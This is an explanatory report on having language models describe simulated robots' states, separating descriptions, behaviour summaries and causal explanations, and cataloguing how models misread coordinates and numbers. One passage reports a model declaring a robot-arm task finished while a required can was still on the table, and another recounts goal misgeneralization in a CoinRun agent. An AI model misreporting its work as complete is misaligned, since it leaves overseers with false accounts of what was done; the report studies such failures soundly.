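# Describing simulated robots' states with a language model, and whether the descriptions explain learned behaviour

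## What is a robot's state, and what is the difference between describing it and explaining it?

A simulated robot is a body of rigid parts and joints that exists only inside a simulator, a program that computes how the body moves from moment to moment under gravity, friction and the force of its motors. The simulator represents the body as a list of numbers called the state vector, which includes positions, angles and velocities. The list is exact, but almost nobody can picture the robot from it. Researchers have therefore begun to give the list to a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to answer written requests, and have it write a description such as "the robot is in the southern area". They use these descriptions to name and summarise learned behaviours, to explain them to people and sometimes to train the robot further.

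These uses depend on different things being true. A description of where the robot stands can be correct even if nobody knows what the robot usually does, and someone who knows both may still not know why the robot behaves that way.

### The Ant and its 39 numbers

A common test body is the Ant. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, part of the documentation for a public collection of simulated environments, describes a torso with four legs, each leg in two parts, and eight hinges that hold the nine pieces together. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, ran an Ant in a physics simulator called Isaac Gym and gave it this state vector:

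| Part of the state vector | Numbers | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| Base position | 3 | where the torso is (x, y and height z) |
| Base velocity | 3 | how fast the torso moves along each axis |
| Angular velocity | 3 | how fast the torso turns |
| Rotation | 3 | yaw, pitch and roll of the torso |
| Gravity direction | 3 | which way is down |
| Joint angles | 8 | how far each hinge has bent |
| Joint velocities | 8 | how fast each hinge is bending |
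| Previous action | 8 | what the motors did one step earlier |

That makes 39 numbers. The designer of a simulated ant chooses how many to include. The Farama version has 105, and Rho and colleagues mention an earlier one with 26. The choice affects which generated sentences the list can support. None of these 39 numbers records whether a foot is touching the ground or how slippery the floor is, so they would not directly support a sentence about slipping. A generated statement that the supplied data contradict or do not support is a hallucination.

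"South" is not in the list either. The word comes from a convention that a negative y means south of the origin, where x and y are both zero.

### Actions, policies and skills

The robot moves when an action sets its motors. In the Farama version, an action is eight numbers between −1 and 1, one for the torque (turning force) at each hinge. The simulator applies the torques, calculates the motion over a short time step and produces the next state, and then the cycle repeats.

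A policy is the rule that picks the action from the state. In the usual notation, given in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, π(a|s). Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode (one run) onwards.

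In reinforcement learning, the method behind nearly all of this work, a computer adjusts the Ant's policy by trial and error to raise a score. The score for one step is called the reward. In one of the tasks that Rho and colleagues used, the program picks a random goal point, with each coordinate between −50 and 50, and gives a reward of 1 when the Ant comes within 3 units of it. Training tries to raise the return, which is the total reward over the whole episode. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Rho and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their skill training, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

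The main experiments had no goal and no task reward. Before each episode, the program drew a short random vector, z (two numbers for the Ant), and held it fixed until the episode ended. The policy received z together with the state, so it is written π(a|s,z). The program then gave the robot a reward for moving differently under different values of z. This reward is called "intrinsic" because it depends on the robot's own movement and not on success at a task. After enough training, a single network can produce a range of behaviours, called skills, and z selects among them.

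### Why people want words for it

The policy in these experiments is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units. If it takes in 41 numbers (state plus skill) and outputs eight, it has about 110,000 adjustable weights. A person can inspect every weight and still learn almost nothing about where the Ant will go.

Skills add another problem because training doesn't name them. Rho and colleagues write that after training, "we lack knowledge about which z leads to the desired behavior". One can step through the values of z at fixed intervals, or sample some and watch hundreds of trajectories for each, but both methods are slow. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) instead collects people's labels for behaviours such as running, walking and jumping. A language model that could name the skills would save a lot of labour.

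Some skills may not be meaningful enough to name, though. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that on robots with many joints the skills from METRA, a leading method of this kind, "fail to yield meaningful behaviors". Rho and colleagues point out that some older methods stop improving once a second network can tell the skills apart. The network can do this from tiny numerical differences, so two skills may look identical to a person. A language model prompted to name a skill will probably produce a name whether the robot is walking or only twitching.

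Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, are concerned that people with no training in machine learning will work alongside robots and need to know why a robot did something. Ordinary language suits these people because they can read it without special knowledge. But in the researchers' user studies, laypeople had trouble spotting hallucinated facts, so the readers who most need ordinary-language accounts are poorly equipped to catch errors in them.

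### Three claims of rising strength

A state description is a sentence about one state, such as "It is south of the origin." Rho and colleagues give an example in which x is 6.5 and y is −0.5, with the rule that a y below zero means the southern area, so the correct description is that the robot is in the southern area. One state is enough to show that such a sentence is false, by comparing y with zero. If y had been 0.5, the sentence would have been wrong. Because the simulator holds the exact numbers, a line of code can compute the correct answer, the ground truth, for any number of states. A correct description can still be coarse, since an Ant at y = −0.5 gets the same words as one at y = −40.

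**"This skill walks south"** is a behaviour summary, because it describes what the robot tends to do. A single state cannot settle whether it is true, since an Ant with a southward velocity at one instant may be stumbling or turning round. Checking it means fixing z, running the policy many times from different starting positions and looking at where the trajectories go. If most of them drift east, the summary is false. The summary doesn't specify what share of trajectories must go south, so whoever checks it has to choose a threshold, preferably beforehand.

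If the Ant is described as walking south, both the walking and the direction need checking. A plot of its x and y positions would confirm that it moves south but not that it walks, because a rolling Ant can also travel far. Rho and colleagues ended an episode whenever the torso dropped below 0.31 metres, because they wanted the Ant to walk and not "roll". They say rolling often happens when an agent tries to maximise every part of its state.

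**"It walks south because the goal is there."** This is an explanation. Unlike the other two, it implies that the Ant would have gone somewhere else if the goal had been somewhere else. If the goal was in the south every time, no number of recordings of the Ant walking south can test this.

A completely accurate description of a state and an action can leave open which strategy produced the action. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid, where an "engineer" clears rubble. The engineer is at position (1, 0) and moves east. It might be following a strategy of removing rubble as soon as it finds any, or of visiting every unexplored room before removing any. Both strategies produce the same move from this state and differ only at a later step.

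Philosophers of science have long distinguished describing from explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants explained, such as how the species develops or behaves. Theories of explanation disagree about what the guidebook lacks, but the interventionist account fits robots particularly well. On this account, described in the encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A factor that could change without changing the outcome is not part of the explanation. The stock example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain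 the outcome.

For the Ant, we can test this explanation by moving the goal. If the Ant's path stays the same, the goal, like the pills, doesn't explain it. Sometimes the test is unnecessary. The skill policy of Rho and colleagues receives 39 state numbers and two skill numbers, none of which is a goal position, and it was trained without a goal. "Because the goal is there" is therefore false of that policy taken alone. It could be true of the larger system they built for the goal task, where a second policy receives the goal and selects a suitable skill.

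An explanation can be tested by changing the surroundings or by changing something inside the network, then checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of the second kind on an agent that pushes boxes to targets. The researchers decoded a planned route from the network's internal activity after four steps, altered that activity, and found that the agent then formed and carried out a different plan with a longer route than necessary. This is much better evidence that the activity worked as a plan than any resemblance between the decoded route and the path the agent took.

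The research literature uses the word "explanation" more loosely than this report does. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers, sorts their methods by what they explain (a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action), and counts summarising a policy as a way of explaining it. By this report's stricter standard, a summary alone is not an explanation. Some methods look for what would have to change in a state for the policy to act differently, but Saulières notes that they are under-represented in this field.

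### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. For a robot, a faithful explanation correctly identifies what drives the policy's actions. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, "The third hinge was bending faster than usual" might be the real reason for a turn without convincing anyone.

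A language model can describe a robot's state and behaviour correctly but explain the behaviour wrongly. Suppose someone trains an Ant to reach a goal, and the goal happens to lie in the south in every training episode. The policy receives the goal's coordinates along with its own state. After training, a language model receives a state with y at −0.5 and part of the trajectory, and writes, "The robot is in the southern area and is walking south because the goal is there." Someone can confirm the position with a line of code and the walking with a hundred trajectories, and the goal is indeed in the south. But when the goal is moved to the north, the Ant still walks south, so the explanation was wrong. The Ant had learned to go south whatever the goal coordinates were, which earned the same reward during training as following the goal would have.

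Every fact in that sentence that a reader could look up was correct, but the "because" was false, and only moving the goal would have exposed the error. A panel of readers would very likely have approved the explanation, since it was the most natural one to give. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation.

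Measuring whether an explanation makes its readers better at a task also doesn't show whether it describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at the task, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used.

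Something very close to the invented Ant example has happened in practice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall, so the description "It runs right to get the coin" would have fitted every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

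With the coin ruled out, the agent might still have been heading for the wall or simply heading right. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Changing the conditions in this way only rules out the explanations the change was designed to separate, and there may be others nobody has thought of. In the same experiment, the critic, a second network trained to estimate future reward, produced its highest estimates just before the wall. The answer to what the agent was after therefore depended on whether it was inferred from the agent's actions or from the critic's estimates.

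The coin does explain how the agent came to run right, because the agent would never have learned to do so if the coin had been elsewhere during training. Langosco and colleagues have evidence for this. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much better at going for the coin. But this explanation lets us predict what a retrained agent would do. It gives no reason to expect that the agent already trained will turn round when somebody moves the coin, which is how most people would take the sentence.

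The corresponding check inside a network is similar. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss language models rather than robots, but their definition also applies here. An explanation is faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. They describe an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, suppressed the internal activity that seemed to stand for Texas, and put in activity for California. The model answered "Sacramento". If the activity they replaced had not contributed to the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

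Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and over which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. They argue that any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model does, so somebody can nearly always find an input where it fails. For example, an Ant might follow its goal anywhere within 40 units of the origin but head south whenever the goal is further out. "Because the goal is there" would then be a good explanation for goals over most of the plane but a false one for goals near the edges.

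## How is a language model asked to put a state into words?

Rho and colleagues needed a description of every state their robots reached in training, because their method compares the descriptions of successive states. Nobody could have written them all by hand, so they built a short chain of programs around a language model to generate them. They also published the prompts (the written requests the model receives) and sample answers, which let readers follow a single state from the simulator to the finished sentence.

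### From numbers to a sentence

The process starts with an annotator, fixed code that writes the numbers in the robot's state as text. In the published Ant example, it produces one line giving the robot's x, y and z coordinates as [6.5, -0.5, -0.3] and another giving its rotation as [0.9770, 0.1942, 0.0884, 0.0012].

The prompt begins with the task of describing the state of a robot moving on a plane. It then lists the numbers, followed by a rule that the robot is in the south if y is below 0 and in the north otherwise. The model has to give the robot's [x, y] position if it is in the north, but state only that it is in the southern area if it is in the south. In both cases, the answer must end with the keyword "Description:" and the finished sentence.

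The model was gpt-4-turbo, a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the sample answer, it writes out its working and ends with "Description: The robot is located in the southern area." A parser, also fixed code, keeps only the text after "Description:", so the model can write as much working as it needs and the next program still finds the sentence in a predictable place.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Rho and colleagues set it to 0, which means always taking the most probable token. They could then treat the model as a mathematical function with one description for each state:

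description(s) = LLM(prompt, g(s))

Here s is the state and g is the annotator. Commercial models' outputs can still vary slightly at temperature 0, and elsewhere the paper states a more modest aim, a "consistent, low-variance" measure.

The number of states was a bigger problem. One batch of Ant training data holds 32,768 transitions, and the policies that Rho and colleagues later used were trained for 20,000 updates. Even if each update used only one new batch, that is about 655 million states, far too many to send to a commercial model one at a time. So they rounded the states to a limited set of values and cached the descriptions. When a later state rounds to the same values as an earlier one, the program reuses the stored description, which also removes the leftover randomness for that state.

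If the program rounds positions to whole units, the square from −50 to 50, where the researchers placed goals in a later task, contains 101 × 101 = 10,201 positions. These would need at most 10,201 queries if the prompt contained nothing else. But the prompt also contains the height and the rotation, and any difference in those that remains after rounding leads to a new query, even though the answer doesn't depend on them.

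Rounding also shifts the boundary between north and south. An Ant at y = −0.4 is in the south, but its y rounds to 0, which the rule counts as north. The model would then describe the rounded state correctly but get the robot's actual position wrong.

### What the Ant's sentence leaves out

Rho and colleagues define the annotator as translating the state into language "without any addition or loss of information". The published Ant prompt leaves out most of the state vector, so it doesn't fit this definition.

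| Stage | What remains of the Ant's state |
|---|---|
| State vector | 39 numbers |
| Text in the prompt | x, y, z and four numbers for the rotation |
| Description of a northern state | x and y |
| Description of a southern state | the fact that y is below 0 |

The model doesn't receive the velocities, the joint angles or the previous action. It doesn't receive the direction of gravity either, but this can be worked out from the rotation. The numbers it does receive don't show whether the Ant is walking or standing still. If the model wrote that the robot "is moving", it could only have got this from the prompt's opening sentence, which is the same for every state.

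Much of this loss is deliberate, because whoever writes the prompt decides which differences between states appear in the descriptions. On the whole-unit grid, each of the 5,151 northern positions has its own sentence, while the 5,050 southern positions all share one. This suited Rho and colleagues, who wanted the Ant to stay in the north and whose training method rewards changes in the description. Someone who wanted to know where an Ant had been would need a different prompt.

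The example state is also impossible. A height of −0.3 would put the middle of the torso under the floor, assuming the floor is at 0. Training could not have produced it, since an episode ends once the torso drops below 0.31 metres. The same three numbers appear in the robot-arm prompts as the position of the arm's hand, so they are probably placeholders that somebody typed in. The model's answer doesn't mention the height, because the prompt contains no information about a floor and its only question is about north and south. A correct description is therefore no evidence that the state was sensible, since the descriptions would be the same if a faulty simulator sank every robot into the ground.

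The rotation is ambiguous because the prompt doesn't specify the order of its four numbers. They form a quaternion, in which one number encodes how far the body has turned and the other three encode the axis it turned around. Some programs put the amount of turn first and others put it last. If it comes first, the Ant is tilted by about 25 degrees, but if it comes last, the Ant has turned almost 180 degrees about a nearly horizontal axis and is lying on its back. The order doesn't matter for a question about north and south, but a model asked whether the robot was upright would have to guess it.

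### A description that changes its subject

In another experiment, a simulated Franka robot arm had to push a cube around a table. The state vector has 16 numbers: the position and rotation of the cube, the position and rotation of the arm's hand (its "end effector"), and two numbers for the gripper. The prompt includes the two positions from this vector, plus the coordinates of the origin, where the cube starts.

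The description the model has to give depends on whether the cube has moved and in which direction. While the cube is at the origin, the description gives the distance between the hand and the cube. Once the cube has moved north, the description gives the cube's x and y coordinates and leaves out the hand. If the cube has moved south, the description is again a fixed sentence about the southern area.

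Rho and colleagues changed the prompt to include the distance between the hand and the cube because the hand starts as far from the cube as the set-up allows. If the prompt asked only about the cube, the description would stay the same until the arm happened to hit it. Including the distance makes the description change as the hand gets closer.

In the sample answer for an unmoved cube, the hand is at [6.5, -0.5, -0.3] and the cube is at [0, 0, 0]. The model has to take the difference along each axis, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

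√(6.5² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = √(42.25 + 0.25 + 0.09) = √42.59 ≈ 6.53

Every step in the model's working is correct, but its description, "The distance is 6.53 units," leaves out the direction. The hand could be anywhere on a sphere of that radius around the cube, and the description would stay the same if the arm circled the cube at that distance.

The working also describes the hand as "aiming to approach an object", but the prompt includes no velocity, and one position isn't enough to tell whether a hand is approaching anything. The wording most likely comes from the start of the prompt, which describes an arm approaching an object. In this case the parser removes the phrase because it comes before the keyword.

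The rules themselves depend on rounding. A simulated cube that nobody has touched may well sit at 0.0003 instead of exactly 0, and without rounding it would not match the origin. (An unmoved cube also has a y of 0 and so meets the condition for north, but in the sample the model applied the rule that the researchers intended.)

A few lines of ordinary code could do everything in these examples. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write such code in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*. They describe the robot, its state vector and their requirement to ChatGPT or Claude, and ask once for a function that returns 1 for an acceptable state and a lower value for any other. For the Ant, the generated function checks whether y is above 0. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that tends to flip over, it checks whether the body's angle has passed 1.57 radians,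 or 90 degrees.

Yang and colleagues object that querying a model at every step, as Rho and colleagues do, takes a lot of computation. Code avoids these queries, and a person can read it and test it on any state. It may still contain a bad rule, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and it returns a score instead of a sentence. But a separate query for each state seems to add little when somebody can state the rule as plainly as "y below 0 is southern". Separate queries are easier to justify when nobody knows how to write the rule down.

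### How much the annotator has already decided

The annotator in the Ant example copies numbers into text. Other annotators interpret the numbers, which determines part of the description before the language model runs.

*PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) gave GPT-4o the states of three simple games, either raw or decoded by a script. In a frozen-lake game, the script turns "State: 6" into a sentence placing the player at row 1, column 2 of a 4×4 grid (counting from 0, since 6 = 1 × 4 + 2). In a taxi game, the same 6 means the taxi is at row 0, column 0, the passenger is at the Green location and the destination is Yellow. A model given only the 6 has to apply the right formula for each game correctly. Decoding can also lose information. In blackjack, the script turns a hand of 10, 6 and 4 into a total of 20 and omits the individual cards.

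An annotator can also work out spatial relations. In *Integrating LLMs and Decision Transformers for Language Grounded Generative Quality-Diversity* (Salehi and Doncieux, 2023), a simulated robot drove for 400 steps around a room with household objects and coloured floor tiles. Code recorded the tile colour and any nearby objects at points along the route, 40 steps apart in the published example. For instance, it wrote "to the north of fridge" when the robot was at (20.6, 49.5) and the fridge was at (22, 28). Two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 generation then turned these notes into prose, under instructions to leave out all numbers.

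Doing the geometry in code removed one source of error, since the models didn't have to compare coordinates, but the descriptions still sometimes included hallucinated objects or skipped parts of the route. The notes also omit anything the robot did between two recorded points, so the models had no information about it. When Salehi and Doncieux added a map of the room and the objects' coordinates to the prompt, the descriptions became far less coherent. These were 2023 models, so newer ones may well do better.

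The annotator can read exact positions from a simulator's memory, but has to estimate them when using a camera. *Language Movement Primitives* (2026) fills in a template sentence with each object's name, position and orientation. A classifier names the objects in the camera image, and depth measurements give their positions. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then receives the sentences and the image. If the classifier mistakes a bowl for a cup, the sentence will be wrong, but the model may be able to detect the error from the image.

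A person decides what all these annotators include. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, gave that decision to GPT-4. Their simulated scenes draw on 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, which the simulator lists as text. GPT-4 receives the task, for example one involving "something that holds water", and judges whether each kind of object or feature is relevant, one at a time. A program then turns the chosen features back into an image in which the relevant objects are ones and everything else is zeros. The researchers train the policy on this image.

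The Ant's sentence leaves out the joint angles, but the Ant's policy still receives them and may be acting on them. In Peng and colleagues' system, the policy never receives the features that GPT-4 leaves out. If the list of relevant features doesn't include colour, then "it picked that bowl because it was red" can't be true of the policy. The list therefore rules out some explanations, but it doesn't show which of the remaining features the policy uses.

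### Supplying the numbers without writing them as digits

A model can also receive a state in a form other than ordinary text. One method, binning, divides the range of each number into intervals and gives each interval its own token. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot arm that pushes objects around a table, using a vision-language model with about 3 billion weights. The state contains only the x and y coordinates of the arm's tip. They limited x to between −0.3 and 0.35, divided that range into bins and added tokens named "s0", "s1" and so on to the model's vocabulary.

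Binning makes the input short and regular but loses detail. With 50 bins, for example, each x token would cover a width of 0.013, and any two positions within that width would get the same token. All values beyond the limit fall into the last bin, so 0.36 and 0.60 would also get the same token. The model must be trained on the new tokens before it can interpret them, so prompting alone is not enough.

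Wulff and colleagues had the model write a sentence about the robot's next action and compared it with a reference sentence using two measures of word overlap. Including the state tokens raised the scores only slightly, from 0.446 to 0.460 on one measure and from 0.136 to 0.150 on the other. Neither measure shows whether the model interpreted the arm's position correctly.

*ROSA* (2025) uses bins for the model's output instead of its input. The model receives a camera image and an instruction and learns to produce the robot's state as tokens, which a formula converts back into approximate numbers.

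Changing the language model itself can make binning unnecessary. In *KALM* (2024), Pang, Yang and colleagues added small networks to Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. One of these networks converts a whole state vector into the kind of internal vector that the model normally uses for a token, so the state doesn't have to be written as digits. The state has 10 numbers in a simulation with five movable balls and 91 in one with a robot arm.

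The researchers then trained the model on trajectories paired with the goals they achieved, such as moving the blue ball in front of the red one. One training task was to "explain" a trajectory in words. The model's accuracy exceeded 85 per cent even when the request was worded differently from those in training. But the researchers scored answers by matching keywords against the correct label, so a model could do well by naming the goal. Naming the goal is closer to summarising the behaviour in one trajectory than to explaining it, and it doesn't show that the model could report a ball's coordinates.

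This approach is also less convenient than prompting. A person can edit one rule in a prompt to have the Ant described in terms of east and west, whereas this approach needs new input layers and more training for a robot with a different state vector. Pang and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, and they warn that this may damage the general knowledge that made a language model attractive. A person also cannot read the converted state to check what the model received.

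### Showing the model a picture

*Language-Forcing* (2026) prompts a model to describe a humanoid robot from images, including how its limbs are arranged and where it is in relation to objects. The answer has one paragraph on the task's progress and another on what is likely to happen next, which the model is told to word tentatively. A picture shows a body's posture directly, whereas a model given eight joint angles has to work the posture out. But a picture doesn't give coordinates, one limb can hide another, and a single frame doesn't show speed.

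When Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments with images, they had no coordinates, and nothing in the pictures indicated left or right. They used the colour of the ground instead, with phrases such as "ground is blue" and "ground is orange". Images also let them use words that are hard to define numerically. They trained a humanoid towards postures that matched "agent is twisted", and ten people who compared videos picked it as the more twisted robot 90 per cent of the time. CLIP, the model in this experiment, only measures how well an image matches a phrase that a person has supplied, and doesn't write descriptions itself.

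For models that accept only text, *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) converts the whole scene into a fixed-size grid of coloured text characters. The grid preserves the layout, which a model would have to reconstruct from a list of coordinates, but any detail smaller than one character is likely to be lost.

A prompt can also combine numbers with images. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six leading models as controllers of a simulated robot arm. At each turn, the model receives two camera images and 12 numbers as text (three for the hand's position, six for its orientation and three for the gripper). The prompt explains much more than the Ant prompt does, including that distances are in metres, that the z-axis points up and how the rotation is formatted. It also warns that a gripper value of 1 means only that the model has commanded the gripper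 to close, which a model could otherwise easily misread as "the robot is holding the mug". To tell whether the gripper is holding something, the model has to check the measured finger positions, which are near 0 when the gripper has closed on nothing.

With every movement, the model must write a one- or two-sentence note describing the state it observes and explaining why it chose that movement. The notes also serve as a memory, because each new request includes all the earlier numbers and notes but only the two most recent sets of images. Late in an episode, the notes may be the main record of where the objects were at the beginning, and the model can't check them against the earlier images.

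The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 44 per cent of its episodes. This figure depends on seeing, planning and moving together, so it doesn't measure how accurately the models described the scene. But at least one failure seems to come from misreading the scene. Claude Opus 5.5, running at low reasoning effort, had to put a can of alphabet soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, then declared the task finished while the soup was still on the table. The 12 numbers describe only the arm, so the model had to identify the soup from the images.

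## Why does the model misread numbers and coordinates?

A model given exact coordinates as text doesn't have to find objects in a picture, but it can still misread the coordinates. It may drop a minus sign, compare two decimals incorrectly or confuse one number in a list with the one next to it. Under the Ant's rule for north and south, −0.5 is south and 0.5 is north, so dropping the minus sign reverses the direction in the description without making the sentence less fluent.

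Language models have become much better at reading numbers since 2024. But a better model doesn't remove the errors caused by the prompt, which may leave out information needed to interpret the numbers.

### Numbers as tokens

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Most tokenizers choose these pieces by how often characters occur together in ordinary text, and ignore place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the best-known example. A tokenizer often cuts 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". Models have then ranked 9.11 above 9.9, as if they had compared 11 with 9. A tokenizer can also cut the same number differently depending on the surrounding text.

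Large whole numbers have a related problem. Standard tokenizers split 100400 into "100" and "400", as *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out. Nothing in the first piece shows that it stands for a hundred thousand, so the model has to learn this from examples. The paper proposes grouping digits in threes on both sides of the decimal point and marking each group with its magnitude.

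Users of a commercial model can't change its tokenizer, but they can change how the annotator writes numbers. Suppose a prompt gives the height of an Ant's torso as 0.4 metres and the lower limit as 0.31. A model that treated the digits after the point as whole numbers would compare 4 with 31 and wrongly report that the robot had fallen. If the annotator always wrote two decimal places, the same model would compare 40 with 31 and get the right answer.

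Tokenization may not be the whole cause. 9.11 is smaller than 9.9 as a decimal but comes after it as a software version number, and the text that models learn from contains both orders. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) found that models differ a good deal in how well they handle different ways of writing a number, but warns that the experiment didn't vary the tokenizers and so cannot show that they caused the differences.

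### Misread numbers in MountainCar

In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) quote some of the sentences in which models misread a simulated state. They tested GPT-3.5 and the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All three models are long out of date, so their error rates don't describe current models, but the sentences show what a misreading looks like.

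The researchers trained agents on simulated tasks that included balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and moving a block with a robot arm. They then gave the language models a description of the task and a stretch of recorded states, actions and rewards. In about 2,000 queries, the models had to predict the agent's next action or state, or work backwards to a missing one. The researchers prompted the models to write out their reasoning before answering.

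In the MountainCar task, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The car often has to drive left first to gain momentum. The state is only two numbers, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The goal is at position 0.5.

At one step, the car's position was −0.5729, but the smaller Llama model left out the minus sign and wrote that the car was "still relatively far from the goal ([0.5729] vs. 0.5)". The car was far from the goal, at a distance of 0.5 − (−0.5729) = 1.0729, but a position of 0.5729 would be 0.0729 beyond it. The prompt included the rule that an episode ends at 0.5, so the model had enough information to rule out that position.

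Another error involved three successive states, which the prompt gave in scientific notation:

| Step | Position in the prompt | As a decimal | Velocity in the prompt | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −4.0838 × 10⁻¹ | −0.40838 | 1.7447 × 10⁻³ | 0.0017447 |
| 26 | −4.0849 × 10⁻¹ | −0.40849 | −1.0230 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.0001023 |
| 27 | −4.104 × 10⁻¹ | −0.4104 | −1.9 × 10⁻³ | −0.0019 |

The position falls from -0.40838 to -0.4104, so the car is moving left. The same Llama model wrote that it was "moving to the right (position is increasing)" and that its velocity was decreasing. The most likely explanation is a lost minus sign, since the positions would rise without it. But the statement about velocity is correct, and it would be wrong without the minus signs. The model seems to have lost the signs in the position column and kept them in the velocity column, so flipping every sign would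 not correct its descriptions.

Checking the numbers could have exposed this error too. In MountainCar, each new position is the old position plus the new velocity, and −0.40849 − 0.0019 rounds to −0.4104. A negative velocity means the car is moving left, even if the position column seems to show otherwise.

Some numbers in these prompts are codes rather than quantities. Action 0 means accelerating to the left, 1 means not accelerating and 2 means accelerating to the right. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model sometimes described action 0 as "no acceleration". Lu and colleagues suggest that the models used the ordinary meaning of zero, "nothing", instead of the prompt's definition.

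To count the errors, the researchers gave each model the last four states and actions at each of 50 steps of MountainCar. They then asked it to judge a proposed next action, which was sometimes the agent's real action. A person read the answers and sorted the errors into six types, and one answer could contain several types.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
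| Task understanding | treating it as a mistake to overshoot the goal | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Logic | finding no reason for a car that must go right to accelerate right | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| History | reporting acceleration to the right after three actions to the left | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Physics | expecting a car to keep its momentum uphill without accelerating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mathematics | ignoring a minus sign | 2 | 25 | 2 |
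| Missing information | misjudging when the car has to change direction | 9 | 10 | 13 |

The smaller Llama model made 25 mathematical errors and each of the others made two, so using a stronger model already helped a lot in 2024. These counts probably understate the misreadings, because the paper lists the −0.5729 answer as an example of misunderstanding the task rather than a mathematical error. The two stronger models mostly made other kinds of error, such as describing overshooting as a risk when the goal was to get past 0.5.

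Lu and colleagues also report that the mathematical errors seldom made a model's final decision much worse. This finding matters less when the goal is an accurate description, because scoring only the decisions would have missed the false statements about where the car was and which way it was going.

### Turning a quantity into a category

To use words like "southern", "crouching" or "fast", a model has to decide which category a number falls into. Lu and colleagues happened to test this skill on the pendulum task, where the action is a single number, the turning force. They divided the range of possible forces into ten equal bins and asked the models which bin the agent's next action would fall into. In another version, they asked for the action's value.

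The Llama model with 8 billion weights chose the right bin at most 10.87 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten bins. When it gave the value instead, its accuracy reached 47.73 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored 39.19 per cent with bins and 56.82 per cent with values.

Predicting the value required no more precision than predicting the bin, because the researchers' code sorted each predicted value into the same ten bins and checked whether it landed in the same bin as the real action. The two versions differed in whether the model or the code did the sorting.

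Sorting takes several small steps. Suppose the range runs from −2 to 2, so that each bin is 0.4 wide, and the action is −0.7. The model has to measure the distance from the bottom of the range, divide by the width and round up:

(−0.7 − (−2)) ÷ 0.4 = 1.3 ÷ 0.4 = 3.25, which is in the fourth bin.

Dropping the minus sign would give 6.75, which falls in the seventh bin. The rule for north and south has only two bins, divided at zero, so it is about as easy as such a task can be. Choosing one of ten speeds, or working out a compass direction from two velocities, would require more of this arithmetic.

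Errors can accumulate over several steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. Finding the distance between the Franka arm's hand and its cube takes about eight steps (three subtractions, three squares, a sum and a square root). With p = 0.99, the answer would be right about 92 per cent of the time, and with p = 0.999 about 99 per cent. A model that checks its work can do better than these figures.

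### Long lists without labels

If an annotator copied all 39 of the Ant's numbers unlabelled into a prompt, a model asked how fast the Ant was moving north would need the fifth number, the velocity along y. The fourth and sixth are also velocities, along x and z, so a model that miscounted by one would still report a believable speed.

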